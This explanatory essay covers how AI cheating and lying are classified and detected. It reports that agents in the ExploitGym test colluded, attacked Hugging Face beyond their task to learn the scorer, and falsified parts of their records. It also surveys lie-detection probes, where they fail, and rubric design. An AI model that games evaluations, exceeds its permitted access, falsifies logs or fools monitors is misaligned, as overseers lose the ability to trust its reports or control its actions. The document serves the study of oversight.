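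Cheating doesn't fit the usual division between success and failure. When a model extracts a hidden answer, evaluators learn little about whether it can write the program, but they do learn that it has some skill at finding weaknesses and is willing to break the rules. Evaluators could report honest solutions, honest failures and cheating separately, so that readers can count each in the way that suits their decision. A security team might also want to separate exploiting a bug from using a forbidden shortcut, since the two need different fixes.

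### The same act under different motives

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

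METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked, although what they did could naturally be described as an attempt to steal the test's answers. They already had a way to produce the required answers but believed, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that the test's developers had accidentally made impossible.

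The agents attacked another company's systems whatever their motive, but the motive matters to the people who design the tests. If the agents wanted the answers, better protection for the answer keys might remove the incentive. If they wanted to learn about the scorer, protecting the keys would do little, and removing impossible tasks might help more.

Overseers also need to know whether an agent misunderstood what it was allowed to do, because if it did, clearer instructions might have prevented the attack. METR's evidence suggests that misunderstanding was not the cause, because agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

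The agents' motive is less certain than the fact that the attack took place. METR inferred the motive from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records that METR evaluated, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from the data. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The hundreds of agents involved in the attack may not all have had the same motive, so "mainly" is an important qualification.

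### Lies, errors, role-play and misleading truths

Beliefs and motives also determine whether a false report is a lie. In these invented examples, an agent has deleted a failing test.

| Case | The agent's statement | Is it false? | Does the agent think it is false? | Is the agent trying to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "I deleted no tests" | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Error | "I deleted no tests", after losing track of the deletion | Yes | No | No |
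| Role-play | "I deleted no tests", as a line for a character in a story the user requested | Yes, if taken literally | Yes | No |
| Misleading truth | "Every test in the project passes" | No | No | Yes |

Researchers often define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. By that definition, someone can lie without trying to deceive anyone, for example by saying something they believe is false because the listener asked them to. Someone can also deceive without lying, by saying something true but misleading.

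A detector built for one category will therefore miss some cases in the other. *Telling FIBS* (2026) targets *knowing falsehoods*, responses in which a model asserts at least one thing it believes to be false. It deliberately leaves out deceptive intent and misleading but true statements. That makes the target easier to define, but even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would not flag the last statement in the table.

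In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) suggest a partial remedy of questioning the model and applying a falsehood detector to its replies. A reviewer could ask the agent whether it had deleted any tests. The agent would have to admit the deletion, evade the question or tell a lie that the detector might catch.

### Why examples of deception are hard to label

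Testing a deception detector requires examples that are definitely deceptive and examples that are definitely honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have enough of either. They focus on *strategic deception*, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

A distinction from research on animals can be applied to deception by AI agents. An opossum that plays dead deceives by instinct. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. A poker player who bluffs acts on a prediction about what the opponent will believe. To tell the dog's kind of deception from the poker player's, an observer could check whether the behaviour continues when the target is clearly sceptical. A dog that keeps whining is probably repeating a learned habit.

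The same question arises with a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly, and the summaries could be identical in both cases. Smith and colleagues suspect habit, because the training task was so narrow, but say it would take further investigation to find out.

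Role-play causes a second difficulty. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the US president whether secret documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK would label dishonest, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. When the researchers asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, most rated MASK's prompts much less plausible than a set of real ones. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so their answers don't prove that they thought of the scene as fiction while responding to it.

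A third difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often use one conversation to establish what a model believes, then call it a lie when the model contradicts that belief in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an error, but a benchmark that relied on Gemini's usual answer would count it as a lie.

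A model can even give a wrong answer deliberately and tell the user so. In an early version of another test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, said that a correct answer would help them build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so to disrupt their plan. The benchmark's rule would count the answer as deceptive despite this explanation.

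These examples show that some labels are doubtful, not that most are wrong. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents that take actions, since an agent's actions can contradict what it says. An agent that deletes a test and denies it leaves better evidence than a chatbot that gives two different answers. Even then, a reviewer has to rule out that the agent lost track of the deletion.

### Checking that a model believes otherwise

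In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build test models whose beliefs they could check. They first examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that those models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may be repeating a learned response.

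Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as doing badly on maths questions asked in English or treating the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They kept only the answers in which a trained model's written reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief. The models could have learned to copy this reasoning from their training examples, so the researchers also looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks, such as translation into French, where the form of a verb can reveal the speaker's gender. The models trained to hold a belief about gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of such cases, depending on the base model. A model could complete some of the tasks without using the belief, so a perfect score was not to be expected.

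They then tested four kinds of lie detector. One was a language model that read the transcript, including the reasoning. Another used the tested model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions. The other two were *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The first probe learned from honest and dishonest instructions, and the second from activations as the model answered the question "Did you lie?"

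For comparison, the researchers ran the same detectors on models that were only told to lie about trivia. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
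| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. That score overstates its ability, because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their test can include only lies that someone can already detect, because to prove that a model is lying, researchers must first detect its real belief by some other means.

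The other detectors got worse for more than one reason. Two of them also did badly on models that had only been told to keep the user's gender secret, so they struggled with this kind of lie even when the models had no special training. The "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on those models, which suggests that training caused its later decline.

In tests on 31 models told to lie, detectors generally did better on more capable models, but the best probe on one strong model, GLM 5.1, scored only 0.91. Suppose this score means the probe catches 91% of lies and clears 91% of honest statements. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 reports were lies, the probe would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 89 honest reports. An overseer could use the probe to decide which reports to check, but not to conclude that an agent had lied.

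### What detectors respond to

A lie detector can score well on a test by responding to something that merely accompanies lying in that test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem using 8,916 answers from three models. The models answered factual questions either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

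At first, the researchers placed each answer after the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could separate true answers from false ones just by recognising whether the instructions described a character. To prevent this, they placed both answers after the same character's instructions. They also built a test in which the false answer obeyed an instruction and the true one did not. For example, the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were [11] and (13).

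The scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B. *AUROC* is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe nearly always ranks the false answer higher.

| What the probe learned from | Answers with their own instructions | Answers with the same character's instructions | False answers that obey the format |
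|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including cases where instructions demanded a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes failed once the instructions no longer revealed the answer. The third still worked after that change but failed the formatting test, which suggests that it had partly learned to detect disobedience. An overseer using such a probe might get a warning when an agent honestly refused an instruction but not when it lied as instructed.

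The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. They designed its training to remove the formatting confusion, so its perfect formatting score is not surprising. Its result on the characters is stronger evidence, although other confusions may remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for specific confusions but only 0.171 on the characters, so those tests missed something.

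These scores also depend on how the scorer treats role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer a model gives while playing a flat-earther as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this rule because a false claim can harm a user whatever the model's reason for making it. Smith and colleagues doubt that such an answer has to involve any intent to deceive. The rule makes sense for someone screening medical advice, since false advice puts the patient at risk whether or not the model meant to deceive. But it would give many false alarms to someone looking for a model that is secretly working against its developers.

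### One detector or many

Different kinds of lie may also need different detectors. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested seven kinds of probe on four parts of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies told by open models. It compared probes trained on other examples with a probe trained separately on each part. These are the AUROC scores for a simple linear probe and the separately trained probe, both reading from about two thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

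| Kind of lie | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|
| About whether the model is a human or an AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column shows that the model's activations contained enough information to tell honest from dishonest answers of each kind. In the left-hand column, probes trained on other lies often failed to tell them apart, and sometimes got them backwards. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the separately trained probes read the activations after a follow-up question and may have learned quirks of the part of the collection they were trained on.

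Moustafa and colleagues also used a dataset that divides lies into fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They began with fabrications because a made-up statement directly contradicts a known fact. They note that with an omission or exaggeration, the full truth is often inaccessible. If an agent's report doesn't mention that it deleted a test, a labeller who knows about the deletion can easily label the omission. Whether "a major improvement" exaggerates a small gain depends on how large a gain people think counts as major.

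Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, divided deception more finely, into 16 types that included white lies, evasion, concealment and partial truth. They trained a probe for each type on a small model, Gemma 2 9B, instructed either to be honest or to deceive in that way. On ten collections of deceptive answers, the usual general probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 for each collection raised the average to 0.797.

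That last figure partly reflects choosing probes after seeing their scores. To check how much was luck, the researchers repeatedly chose a probe using half of each collection and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. When they wrote new examples of each type, the matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 types. Narrow categories therefore helped, but an overseer has to know which kind of deception to expect.

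In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about a software fault before two fatal crashes. The model answered truthfully. The general probe wrongly flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the truth went against the role, while the probe for overt lies did not flag it. The general probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

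The scores from the probes for the 16 human categories fell into four groups. One group contained evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies. Another combined overt lies with partial truths and four other types. An overseer who wants to distinguish lies from partial truths may therefore find that the probes for those categories respond to many of the same answers. The study doesn't establish that the model itself lacks the distinction, since all the probes used the same training method and a single layer.

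### Written rules that divide harm differently

Organisations also write categories of harm for *safety classifiers*, programs that screen people's requests to AI systems and the systems' answers. Two sets of rules can use similar words but divide cases differently. In an invented example, one classifier flags "violence" and the other flags "help with crime".

| Request | Number | Violence | Help with crime |
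|---|---|---|---|
| Write a murder scene for a novel | 30 | Yes | No |
| Explain how to injure someone | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explain how to commit tax fraud | 20 | No | Yes |
| Explain why bread rises | 40 | No | No |

The two categories overlap in only 10 cases. If a tester scored the crime classifier against the violence labels, the classifier would appear to catch only 10 of 40 harmful requests and to raise 20 false alarms. The low score would result from the difference between the two rules, since the classifier had applied its own rule perfectly.

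An organisation that has to enforce both rules can record both answers for each request. It can then allow the novel and block the other two, or choose differently, without relabelling the cases.

### One grade or several questions

The same choice arises when a person or a language model grades an agent's work. A single grade is quick, but it can hide the reason for a low mark. In Cooney and colleagues' study, a language model read each transcript and scored its confidence that the model in the transcript was lying from 0 to 10. The researchers counted 8 or more as a lie. A score of 5 could reflect doubt about whether the statement was false, or only about whether the model knew it was false.

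A *rubric* breaks the judgement into narrower questions. Von Klinski and colleagues did something similar when preparing their data. For each question in the data, a language model checked whether the assistant's answer agreed with the facts and whether the character's answer clearly contradicted them, and one of the researchers then reviewed the results by hand. The two studies graded different things, so comparing them can't show which format better matches human judgement.

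Four yes-or-no questions are enough to separate the earlier examples of lies, errors, role-play and misleading truths.

| Question | Lie | Error | Role-play | Misleading truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement false? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the agent know that it was false? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Had the user asked for fiction? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Would it mislead the reader about the work? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
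| Number of "yes" answers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Each column has a different pattern of answers, but adding up the answers gives the lie and the role-play the same score and makes the misleading truth look the least serious. Four yes-or-no questions can produce 16 patterns but only five totals, so a rubric that reduces the answers to a total can lose the distinctions it was written to capture.

Narrow questions also help locate disagreements. Two reviewers might give a job 3 and 6 out of 10 because one missed the deleted test, or because both saw it and disagree about how much it matters. Pointing out the deletion could settle only the first kind of disagreement. But each extra question is another chance for error. If a grader answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four answers will be right 81% of the time. With 20 questions, that falls to 36%.

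Omissions are harder to notice than errors. Without the last question in the table, a misleading truth gets three "no" answers, just as an honest report does. The scorer that the ExploitGym agents faced had a similar gap. The agents identified a risk that it would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not included that check, so a correct answer obtained the wrong way would have passed. A rubric can allow for such gaps by asking the grader whether anything else in the record would change the decision. The grader needs the full record to answer this, because the answers to the listed questions don't show what the list left out.
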